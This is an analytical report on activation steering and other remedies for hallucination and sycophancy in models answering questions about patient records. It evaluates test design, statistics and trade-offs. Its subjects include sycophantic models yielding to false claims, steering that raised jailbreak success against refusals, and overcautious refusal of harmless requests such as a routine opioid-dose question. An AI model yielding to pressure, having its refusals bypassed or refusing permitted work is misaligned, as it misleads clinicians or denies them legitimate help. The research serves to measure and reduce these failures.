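Most questions that clinicians ask about a record contain no false claim or pressure. A steering system that damages even a small share of the answers to these questions could therefore do more harm than it prevents. Tripathi and colleagues looked for damage on normal questions, on legitimate corrections and in the sequences where the steered model gave in earlier. Their results make widespread damage unlikely but can't rule out rare, serious errors, such as a wrong potassium level, because the main measure is not very sensitive to them.

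### Normal questions

Each model answered 625 questions with and without steering. Of these, 600 were neutral questions about the 200 test records, such as which service is listed for Jane Doe. The other 25 were correction questions, which the researchers expected to open the gate and used to test whether steering would then spoil a correct answer. The researchers scored how similar each steered answer was to the unsteered one.

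| Measure | What it compares | Gemma-3-12B | MedGemma-1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore (RoBERTa) | Meaning, using a language model's embeddings | 0.9966 | 0.9965 |
| BERTScore (medical model) | Meaning, using embeddings trained on medical text | 0.9929 | 0.9927 |
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | About 0.985 | About 0.985 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | About 0.981 | About 0.981 |

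The false-claim gate opened on about 4% of the questions and the pressure gate on about 2%. Tripathi and colleagues don't give separate figures for correction and neutral questions, but the 25 correction questions are exactly 4% of the 625, so the false-claim gate may have opened on all of them and on none of the neutral ones. That would be a better result than the overall figure suggests, but the test would then contain no case of the gate opening by mistake on a neutral question, which is the case a hospital should worry about.

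The averages can hide large changes in a few answers. Suppose that 96% of the answers were identical with and without steering, so that each scores 1. The average ROUGE-1 of the remaining 4%, *x*, then has to satisfy

0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × *x* = 0.985,

which gives *x* = 0.625, or about 0.63. In other words, more than a third of the words in those answers differ.

This calculation assumes that a closed gate changes nothing, that the two gates opened on the same questions, and that the models' word choice involves no randomness. If the pressure gate opened on a separate 2% of questions, 6% of the answers could have changed and their average would be 0.75. If word choice was partly random, two unsteered runs would also differ, and steering changed less than the calculation suggests. The changed answers could also be harmless rewordings, and someone would have to read them to find out.

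A high similarity score also doesn't guarantee that steering left correct answers intact. Suppose the unsteered model writes, "Jane Doe is under Medicine with abdominal pain, and the most recent potassium level in her record is 4.2 mmol/L." If the steered model writes 6.2 instead, 19 of the 20 words still match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.95. If steering made this mistake in all 25 answers where the gate may have opened, and changed nothing else, the average over 625 questions would be 0.998, which is higher than the score the researchers report.

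BERTScore has the same weakness. *FinNuE* (2025), a test on financial text, found that BERTScore is largely insensitive to the size of numbers. In nearly 8% of cases, the version with the closest number didn't score higher than the version with the most distant one. *ReEvalMed* (2025) found that BERTScore allows for changes of style in medical reports but doesn't penalise clinically significant errors enough. Developers can use similarity scores to find answers that changed a lot, but not to show that the answers are still correct.

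### How often the gate opens by mistake

The false-claim gates' AUROCs, 0.807 for Gemma and 0.744 for MedGemma, seem too low for a gate that opens on only 4% of normal questions and still catches most false claims. If the scores for normal questions and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, a gate with that 4% rate would open on only about 30% of false claims for Gemma and 20% for MedGemma. Yet steering made Gemma hold out longer in 81% of the pressure sequences and MedGemma in 92%.

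The most likely explanation is that the messages used to measure the AUROC were harder to tell apart than those in the main tests, although the pressure gate must also have helped. "Which service is listed?" is worded so differently from "I rechecked the verified record, and it lists Endocrinology" that even a crude detector could separate them. Real clinicians also write messages that fall in between, such as "Are you sure about the allergy? I thought she took penicillin last year." The 4% figure is a poor guide to how often the gate would open on those. A developer should measure the opening rate on a hospital's own messages, with separate figures for neutral questions, true statements, fair corrections and false claims.

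An AUROC of about 0.8 may not be enough to steer selectively. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) steered two small Qwen models to keep their answers to multiple-choice questions when the user said the answer didn't seem right. A gate estimated whether the model's first answer was correct, with an AUROC of up to 0.81, and turned on the steering only when the answer was probably correct. This raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model by at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points for a perfect gate. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.0 and 1.5 points. For questions about a patient's record, a system can avoid this problem by checking the first answer against the record instead of estimating from activations whether it was correct.

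### Accepting a legitimate correction

A model that never changes its answer keeps its mistakes as well as its correct answers. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether models would correct a mistake when challenged, using 100 cases per model. They put a false answer in the conversation as if the model had given it, for example that Jane's service is Endocrinology. The user then said the answer was wrong and asked the model to check the record again, without giving the right answer.

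| Measure | Gemma-3-12B | MedGemma-1.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected what the record says | 0 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| 95% confidence interval (calculated) | 0% to 3.6% | 0.2% to 7.0% |
| Average value of the false-claim gate | 0.512 | 0.993 |
| Average value of the pressure gate | 0.498 | 0.503 |

The two failures are too few to show that MedGemma is worse than Gemma, and the true failure rate could be as high as one in 14.

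The gate values are more worrying than the failures. MedGemma's false-claim gate was almost fully open nearly every time, although the user had made no false claim. Its 100 values averaged 0.993, and because a gate can't go above 1, at most one of them was below 0.5. The gate seems to respond to the statement that an earlier answer was incorrect, whether or not that is true. Gemma's average of 0.512 could mean that its gate was half open every time or fully open half the time.

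MedGemma probably did well despite this because the steering direction pushes the model to reject whatever the record doesn't support, and in this test the unsupported statement was the model's own. The result could be quite different if the clinician supplied the right answer, because the faithful endings in the contrastive pairs reject what the user has said. Tripathi and colleagues also report only explicit denials, so we don't know how many of the other replies named the correct service.

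Research outside medicine gives good reason to run the harder version of this test. At one layer and strength, Lee's steering reduced the rate at which Qwen3-4B abandoned correct answers from 6.1% to zero. But the share of wrong answers that the model corrected after a challenge also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%, and overall accuracy stayed the same.

Whether this trade is worth making depends on how often the first answer is right. If *a* is the share of first answers that are right, *k* the share of those that the model abandons and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, a challenge changes accuracy by

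Δ = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*.

Qwen3-4B got about 66% of its first answers right. A challenge then raised its accuracy by about 0.7 points without steering and 0.5 points with it, so steering didn't help. If a model that is right 95% of the time changed its answers at the same rates, a challenge would lower its accuracy by 5.1 points without steering and raise it by 0.1 with steering. Steering is therefore much easier to justify for simple questions about a record, which models usually get right. The drawback is that a steered model is less likely to fix a real mistake that a clinician has spotted.

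Lee measured this trade-off with the model answering immediately, and it may be milder when a model can reason first. Without steering, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers with a 96-token limit on its reply to the challenge, and 43.2% with a 1,024-token limit. The share of right answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish users who merely insist from users who provide evidence, a difference that matters in a hospital. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist insistence on a fact-checking dataset. The trained model abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also accepted genuine evidence 48.9 to 53.7 points less often. Steering produced the same kind of trade-off. The attention heads and neurons behind giving in to insistence overlapped substantially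 with those behind accepting evidence, and the steering directions for the two behaviours were partly aligned. Removing the shared part of the directions helped only modestly, and only for some models.

The problem also occurs in larger models and without steering. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But when the same suggestion came from a reliable source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of a user's correct suggestions after a wrong answer.

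A better correction test would therefore vary both the first answer and what the clinician adds. Jane's record again lists Medicine and a potassium of 4.2.

| Model's first answer | Clinician's reply | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | It's Endocrinology | Keep its answer |
| Endocrinology | It's Medicine | Check the record and accept the correction |
| Endocrinology | Pastes the line "Service: Medicine" | Accept the correction |
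| Potassium is 4.2 | The lab has just phoned with a new result of 6.2 | Say that the record has 4.2 and treat 6.2 as a newer, unrecorded result |

In the last case, the clinician may be right and the record out of date. This is the most dangerous case for a system built to reject claims that the record doesn't support. All four unsteered models in Ma and colleagues' study accepted the same evidence less often when the user presented it as a personal claim. For Gemma-3-4B, the acceptance rate fell from 59.8% to 44.7%. Steering could make models accept such claims even less often.

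### Leakage into other behaviour

Tripathi and colleagues' main measure of how separate the two controls remain is the Behaviour Separation Score, an average of four measurements. The paper's text doesn't state the direction score, so the second row below is calculated from the overall average.

| Component | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Little overlap between heads and layers | 97.62 | 85.71 |
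| Angle between directions and between subspaces (average of two scores) | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Steering one behaviour leaves the other alone | 79.31 | 50.00 |
| Behaviour Separation Score | 86.96 | 77.30 |

Gemma does slightly better than MedGemma on the angles but far worse on the effect of steering, so the angles did not predict whether the two controls would interfere. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found the same on a much larger scale. They steered three models, including Gemma-3-12B, and had a language model score the answers for 67 kinds of behaviour. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected another.

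Gemma's score of 50 means that, in practice, nobody can tune the two strengths independently. Increasing the model's resistance to pressure may also make it quicker to deny what a user says about the record. Some of this leakage could help when a message contains both pressure and a false claim, but it is harmful when a fair correction activates the wrong gate.

Steering can also change behaviours it doesn't target. Ong and colleagues found significant effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The typical effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The main pattern was a shift between fuller and shorter answers. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering the model to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. If steering against hallucination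 had a similar effect, the model might leave Jane's allergy out of a summary, and a test that counted only unsupported claims would miss the omission. Ong and colleagues steered every answer, so a gated system should show fewer of these effects, but only in the answers where its gates stay closed.

### Sequences that steering made worse

Steered MedGemma gave in earlier than the unsteered model in 12 sequences, and steered Gemma did so in 48. To find out why, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which attention heads became active during related behaviours such as overclaiming, speculation and conceding a point. They measured how closely each pressure sequence matched these patterns, then trained a simple classifier to separate the harmed sequences from the rescued ones. Its AUROC on held-out records was 0.719 for Gemma and 0.711 for MedGemma.

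The MedGemma figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 12 harmed sequences. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for Gemma.

Tripathi and colleagues suggest that steering may shift these related behaviours and that the shift is connected with harm, though they acknowledge finding only an association. A simpler explanation, unrelated to steering, is that the classifier may only be detecting which sequences the unsteered model resists easily, since a sequence can't count as harmed if that model gives in at the first message. Comparing only sequences in which the unsteered model gave in at the same level, or never gave in, would test this.

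The classifier is also too inaccurate to use for deciding when to switch steering off. For MedGemma, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmed and on rescued sequences) was about 69%. If it were equally accurate on both, switching steering off wherever it predicted harm would avoid about 8 of the 12 harms but lose about 170 of the 551 rescues. For Gemma, it would avoid about 34 harms but lose about 140 rescues. The classifier also uses all four pressure messages, so its prediction comes too late to help.

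A developer could learn more by reading the harmed sequences, whose content Tripathi and colleagues don't describe. If the 48 Gemma cases mostly concerned one kind of fact, such as names or dates, the developer could add contrastive pairs on that kind of fact.

### General ability, refusal and confidence

Steering usually has little effect on general reasoning. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three small models to reduce hallucination, bias or refusal, and the average shift on reasoning tests was below 2%. The shift was small partly because their standard method rejects any combination of layer and strength that noticeably changes the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. Steering too strongly can still make the text less coherent. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, report that steering against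 hallucination cut Llama-3.1-8B's coherence score to 40% at the highest strength, although coherence stayed above 89% in their other five combinations of model and trait.

Models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, and steering them for something unrelated can weaken or strengthen that tendency even when they still score well on general ability. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models towards traits such as openness. When the researchers also used simple tricks to get round the models' refusals, steering raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Steering in a direction that strengthened refusal also made a model decline harmless requests. In a hospital, such a model could refuse a routine question about an opioid dose.

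Siu and colleagues provide the closest evidence to this use, because one of their targets was answers that conflict with a supplied text. Adding a gate reduced side effects, but Llama-3.1-8B still became more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Tang and colleagues instead added a hallucination direction while fine-tuning models on hallucinated answers, then removed it. This changed how often the models refused harmful requests far more than how often they hallucinated. The models became safer, but largely because the fine-tuning data had made them less safe to begin with.

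Researchers disagree about whether a developer can predict such effects. In five of the six models tested by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, the similarity between a steering direction and the model's "refusal direction" explained at least 85% of the variation in the success of one type of attack. Ong and colleagues found that this similarity did not predict the effect on refusal. They used ordinary and borderline requests instead of attacks, so both results could be right, but a low similarity doesn't prove that steering is safe. The timing of the steering may matter too. According to *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering can weaken refusal by changing the first few words of a reply, and Tripathi and colleagues' shift is strongest on those words.

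Steering can also change how confident a model is. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence, and the share of questions the model declined to answer fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows that steering can raise or lower the confidence a model states. Both papers used directions built to change confidence, so they don't show that a hallucination direction does the same. If a hallucination direction did raise confidence, the model might guess when the record has no answer, or state a doubtful value with more certainty.

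None of these studies used patient records, and Tripathi and colleagues report no tests of refusal or stated confidence. Before deployment, developers should compare the steered and unsteered models on questions the patient's record can't answer, legitimate questions about dangerous drugs, and requests the model should refuse.

### A test that could detect rare harm

A stronger test of normal questions would check each claim in every answer on which a gate opened, instead of using similarity scores. Clinicians would check the steered and unsteered answers against the record, without knowing which was which, for unsupported claims and for omissions that matter to care. An answer would count as harmed if the steered version had an error that the unsteered version didn't. For the remaining questions, a program can check that the two answers are identical, provided that the models don't choose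 words at random. Clinicians should also check any answers that differ.

The number of answers to check depends on how much harm a hospital will tolerate. Suppose it accepts one harmed answer per 1,000 normal questions and the gates open on 4% of them. Harm can then affect at most 0.001/0.04, or 2.5%, of the answers on which a gate opened. If the clinicians find no harm in *n* such answers, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below *p* when

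*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.025, *n* is 119. The test needs more answers if the clinicians find some harm.

| Harmed answers found | Answers with an open gate needed | Normal questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 119 | 2,975 |
| 1 | 188 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 250 | 6,250 |

The existing test is far too small by this standard. If the gates opened on 25 of the 625 questions and steering harmed none of those answers, the true rate of harm among such answers could still be as high as 11%.

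The hospital should choose the size of the test in advance and avoid the smallest version, which allows no harmed answers among 119. If steering harmed 0.5% of the answers on which a gate opened, which is well within the limit, this test would still fail the system 45% of the time. A test of 250 answers that allows two harmed ones would fail it only about 13% of the time. The questions should come from different patients, since errors on questions about the same record are likely to occur together.

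The estimate of how often the gates open has to come from the hospital's own messages. If the gates open on 10% of normal questions instead of 4%, the tolerable rate of harmed answers among those questions falls to 1%, and the clinicians would have to check 299 of the answers and find none harmed.

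## Choosing between steering and other remedies

Steering is one of several ways to reduce hallucination in a system that answers questions about patient records. A hospital could also switch to a stronger model, build answers from quotations, have the model review its own answers, or train it to prefer faithful text. No published study seems to compare all of these on the same patient records. Existing studies use different tasks and count different errors, so their results can help a hospital choose which remedy to try first but can't be used to rank the remedies.

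| Remedy | What it needs | Time per answer | Errors it has reduced in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | A commercial contract or bigger hardware | Depends on the model | Giving in to false claims and pressure |
| Quoted answers | A way to find the right sentences | Two or three model calls instead of one | None measured directly |
| Self-critique | Extra prompts | 2 to 4 times as long | Wrong answers of all kinds, including omissions |
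| Preference training | The model's weights and a hallucination detector | Unchanged | Unsupported statements in summaries |
| Steering trained into the weights | The model's weights and questions it can and can't answer | Unchanged | Guessing at trivia |
| Gated steering | The model's activations and contrastive pairs | 1.03 to 1.85 times as long | Giving in to false claims and pressure |

### A stronger model

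Tripathi and colleagues compared 20 configurations on ten patient records. Fourteen were open models and four were commercial models, all unsteered, and the other two were their own steered models. The user sent each model five increasingly forceful messages pressing it to accept a false fact. The last message attributed the false fact to a doctor named in the record. The table gives some of the scores for that message, and the best possible score is 1.

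| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Opus 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (253B) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, unsteered | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B, steered | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
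| MedGemma-1.5-4B, unsteered | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B, steered | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A hospital that can use one of the commercial models may therefore have little need for steering against pressure. The scores are all multiples of 0.1, so each is presumably the share of the ten records on which the model kept its answer. Even a perfect score is compatible with a true rate of 69%, so the table can't separate the models near the top. The comparison also favours the steered models, because Tripathi and colleagues built their steering for this kind of message and gave the other models only a one-line prompt.

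Size alone doesn't explain the results. The paper lists Llama 4 Scout at 17 billion parameters, but that counts only the parameters active for each token. The whole model has 109 billion, close to gpt-oss-120b's total, yet it did almost as badly as the small models. A hospital should test a candidate model instead of assuming that a big one will perform well.

This comparison doesn't measure invented facts, and a stronger model may not help as much with those. In the discharge instructions described earlier, GPT-5 had more hallucinations than Llama-3.1-8B, though it also wrote more relevant text.

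A hospital that has to keep its records on site can still use a fairly large model. Yurt, Karl and colleagues (2026), in *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, ran a compressed version of gpt-oss-120b on a desktop Mac with 96 GB of memory for a competition on answering patients' questions from clinical notes. Their local systems scored above average in two of the four subtasks. One desktop could not serve a whole hospital, but a hospital could use one to test whether the larger model is worth buying hardware for.

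### Answers built from quotations

A system that can only copy sentences from Jane Doe's notes can't write that she is allergic to penicillin unless the notes say so. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes such a system, built for the previous year's competition. Gemma 3 27B picks out the relevant sentences in the notes, then drafts a template for the answer. A program copies the chosen sentences into the template with their numbers, so that a reader can trace each one back to the notes.

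The template is a weak point because the model writes it freely. One of the paper's sample answers places three quotations under a heading that introduces the reasons for an emergency operation. Two are about the patient's ruptured aorta, and one is about how well the wound was healing. Each quotation is accurate, but the answer presents the healing wound as a reason for the surgery.

The competition's 75-word limit caused another problem. The test cases averaged 6.6 essential sentences of about 15 words each, or roughly 97 words, so the system often had to ask the model to shorten the quotations. Shortening can introduce new errors, which a hospital could avoid by dropping the limit.

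*Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2025 Shared Task on Grounded Question Answering* (Soni, Gayen and Demner-Fushman, 2025) compares the entries with a baseline, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to answer with citations. The quoting system at first scored 42.0 overall, and the baseline scored 30.7. After the organisers revised the answer key and compared the answers with ones that clinicians had written, the scores were 38.6 and 38.1. The team that had been first fell to nineteenth. The overall scores are therefore an unreliable basis for choosing a system, and the citation figures under the revised key are more informative.

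| Measure | Quoting system | Prompted Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Essential sentences that it cited | 66.4% | 32.8% |
| Citations that were essential | 34.3% | 65.3% |
| Citations that were at least relevant | 57.6% | 83.7% |

The quoting system found twice as much of the essential evidence, but it still missed a third of it, and more than 40% of its citations were irrelevant. None of the scores measures hallucinations, so we don't know how much quoting reduces them. The note excerpts also averaged only 380 words. Given hundreds of notes, the system could easily quote a potassium level from the wrong hospital stay, producing a hallucination even though the quotation is accurate.

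A hospital can adjust the balance between missing relevant evidence and including irrelevant evidence. On the 20 development cases, a small classifier that Kovács and colleagues trained on synthetic notes found 91% of the relevant sentences, while Gemma found 73%. However, 46% of the classifier's selections were relevant, compared with 56% of Gemma's. The classifier's balance seems better for allergies and current medication, where an omission can be dangerous.

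The ArchEHR-QA 2026 competition has 167 cases. It scores finding the evidence, writing the answer and linking the two as separate subtasks (*Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, 2026). A hospital should test its own system the same way, since a bad answer may come from evidence the system failed to find. Yurt and colleagues found that an off-the-shelf embedding model selected evidence better than classifiers they had fine-tuned, so a first version may need no training.

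Quoting the notes works well when the answer is in one place, such as which service is listed for Jane. It works less well for a question like whether her potassium has improved, because the notes may contain both values but no sentence that compares them.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

*Med-HEAL* tests a remedy that requires only extra prompts. The model answers the question, then looks for the most serious error in its answer. If it finds one, the system retrieves an example answer about a similar patient, and the model writes a new answer of two or three sentences. The model then compares the two answers and keeps the original if the new one is worse.

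The paper reports that, after the correction for judge errors described earlier, DeepSeek-R1-8B's accuracy on questions about discharge summaries rose from 76.9% to 85.9%. The other four models gained between 1.2 and 2.3 points. But for every model, as noted earlier for BioMistral, applying the same correction to the paper's observed accuracies gives a different gain from the one reported.

| Model | Observed accuracy before and after | Corrected gain (calculated) | Reported gain |
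|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% to 81.9% | +6.3 | +9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% to 92.6% | +4.9 | +1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% to 90.1% | +1.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% to 93.4% | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% to 50.8% | −3.8 | +2.3 |

Both sets of figures suggest that self-critique clearly helps DeepSeek and slightly helps the stronger models, but neither shows a reliable gain for BioMistral. Retrieving examples without a critique barely helped the stronger models and lowered BioMistral's accuracy to as low as 48.4%. The paper does not test the critique without the examples. That test would matter to a hospital, because if the critique worked alone, the hospital would not have to build its own collection of examples.

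A simpler prompt may work as well. Qwen3 achieved its best observed result, 94.3%, when instructed to state the answer first and then explain it from the discharge summary.

Self-critique works through a commercial interface, but it is slow. With it, GPT-4o took about 12 seconds per question instead of 4, and Qwen3 took about 38 seconds instead of 10 to 15. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the commercial models. It also counts all wrong answers together, so the gains could come from filling in omissions as much as from removing hallucinations. A model that strongly associates penicillin with allergy lists may well fail to flag a penicillin allergy it invented.

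### Training on corrected summaries

An outside detector can find errors that the model would miss, and training can make the correction permanent. Kuthpadi Seethakantha and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write discharge instructions and revise them with a detector's feedback, as described earlier. They then paired each first draft with its revision, which required no human labelling, and used direct preference optimisation to train the model to make the revision more likely than the draft.

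| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported statements | Contradicted facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on doctors' instructions | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revised with the better detector | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference-trained | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Preference training removed two thirds of the unsupported statements and none of the contradictions. Errors fell from 29 to 15, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.05 if the errors are independent, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The clinicians also rated the trained model's text as more relevant (3.90, up from 3.23), so the model probably didn't reduce errors just by leaving things out. A single clinician counted hallucinations in two smaller models and found that they fell from 26 to 13 in Llama-3.2-3B but only from 15 to 13 in Gemma-3-4B.

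Ordinary fine-tuning on instructions written by doctors nearly doubled the hallucinations, probably because the doctors knew things about their patients that were not in the text the model received. A model trained on these instructions learns to add such details, and it has to invent them. A hospital that wants to train a model on summaries written by its doctors should first remove every statement that the model's input doesn't support.

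Among these remedies, preference training has the most direct evidence of reducing invented facts about patients. That evidence comes from summaries of one section of a record, so a developer would have to repeat the procedure with questions and answers. The procedure mainly needs a detector good enough to produce useful preference pairs. The model can learn the detector's mistakes. For example, a detector that flags "hypokalaemia" as invented when the record gives a potassium of 3.1 would teach the model to avoid a valid inference.

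### Training steering into the weights

Yang and colleagues' method for declining unanswerable trivia questions, CASAL, combines steering with training. For a question the model can't answer, they take the activations *a* at one layer and set a target:

target = *a* + α(*ū* − *k̄*)

Here *ū* and *k̄* are the average activations for unknown and known questions, and α is the strength of the shift. For known questions, the shift goes the other way. Training then adjusts part of that layer to bring its output closer to the targets. The finished model needs no added vector or separate gate, because the layer has learned to shift activations for the two kinds of question in opposite directions.

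Yang and colleagues report that this training worked as well with 640 examples as standard fine-tuning did with 12,800. The 30–40% drop in guessing mentioned earlier is their summary, and the individual results vary more than that.

| Test questions | Unknown questions attempted | Accuracy on known questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, from the web | 50.7% to 32.4% | 95.8% to 90.1% |
| PopQA, new group | 74.4% to 23.4% | 91.1% to 84.3% |
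| EntityQA, after training on TriviaQA | 50.7% to 11.7% | 95.8% to 95.8% |

In the first two results, the model lost about six or seven points of accuracy on questions it could already answer. The third appears to show a gain with no loss of accuracy, but its starting values may be a copying error, because they are identical to those for the TriviaQA web questions and the paper elsewhere gives a starting accuracy of 88.6% for EntityQA. Yang and colleagues also found that always-on steering reduced guessing about as much as CASAL but did more damage to correct answers.

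To adapt CASAL to patient records, a developer would replace known and unknown trivia with questions about documented and undocumented facts, and place the patient's record before each question. For a patient named Jane, "What is Jane's potassium?" could be a documented question and "What reaction did Percocet cause?" an undocumented one. This could teach the model to decline the second question. It probably wouldn't stop the model from adding penicillin to Jane's allergy list, because her record does contain an answer to the question about her allergies. Yang and colleagues have not tested the method on long answers, where the model may know some of the facts and guess the rest.

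### The practical limits of steering

Gated steering requires software that can read and change attention heads while the model generates text. Commercial interfaces normally return only text, so a hospital using a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol would have to rely on the provider to steer it. With an open model, the hardware doesn't have to be expensive. Tripathi and colleagues used one computer with a high-end consumer graphics card.

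Each new model needs its own heads, directions and strengths. The developer can reuse the contrastive pairs but has to record new activations, tune the system again and repeat the safety tests. Results may still be worse on the new model. The same procedure harmed 12 sequences on MedGemma and 48 on Gemma. Fine-tuning a model also changes its activations, so a hospital that wants both preference training and steering should do the training first.

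Steering made MedGemma take 1.85 times as long to answer and Gemma 1.03 times as long. If the detectors added a fixed delay, it would slow the smaller MedGemma proportionally more, but Gemma is only about three times its size, so this can't explain such a large gap. Tripathi and colleagues write that the slowdown is more noticeable in longer or more forceful exchanges, so a developer should time the system on real conversations. Even at 1.85 times, when a 5-second answer would take about 9 seconds, steering is usually faster than self-critique.

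### A hospital with a small local model

The procedure below starts with the cheapest changes and leaves steering until the hospital knows that it has the problem steering addresses.

1. **Try other models.** In *Med-HEAL*, switching from BioMistral to Qwen3-8B improved accuracy far more than self-critique did for any model. If the hardware allows, include a model the size of gpt-oss-120b.
2. **Write a better prompt.** Tell the model to answer only from the record, to keep to the record when the user contradicts it, and to say when the record has no answer.
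3. **Find out which errors remain.** Test neutral questions, questions the record can't answer, false claims and pressure separately, and have clinicians count unsupported statements and omissions. Check whether the necessary notes were in the model's input. If they weren't, fix the search first, because none of the training or steering methods can supply missing notes.
4. **Choose a remedy for the most harmful error.** For invented facts, use quotations where the answer is in one place and preference training for summaries. For guessing when the record is silent, try preference pairs in which the better answer declines, or an adapted version of CASAL. If the model mainly gives in to false claims or pressure, gated steering is the best-supported choice.
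5. **Compare the result with the prompt alone.** Use new patients, and include normal questions and fair corrections. If a remedy only matches the prompt, leave it out.

If the model invents an allergy in 3% of answers to neutral questions but clinicians rarely argue with it, errors that occur when clinicians argue will be the rarer problem. Gated steering would address only that rarer problem, even though its published results are the most striking.

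### A hospital using a commercial interface

Without access to the model's weights or activations, the hospital can't use steering or CASAL. Some providers offer fine-tuning, but the hospital would have to ask whether this includes preference training and whether it may use patient records as training data. Yurt and colleagues point out that privacy rules may prevent a hospital from sending records to any outside service.

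The hospital should first compare several commercial models on its own records. The strongest ones will probably resist pressure well, so the test should focus on omissions, errors in long summaries, and questions the record can't answer. For simple facts, the system can show the source sentence from the notes next to the answer. For summaries, it can use the kind of separate checker described earlier, which doesn't need access to the model's activations.

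Self-critique is most useful on the answers that the checker flags. If the checker flags 10% of answers and revising them triples their time, the average answer takes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 times as long, plus the time for checking. Revising every answer would triple the average time and give the model more chances to change a correct answer. The system should check each revised answer before showing it.

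A provider can replace or update a model without changing anything the hospital sees, so the hospital should ask for a fixed version where possible. It should also keep its test questions and run them again whenever the version changes.
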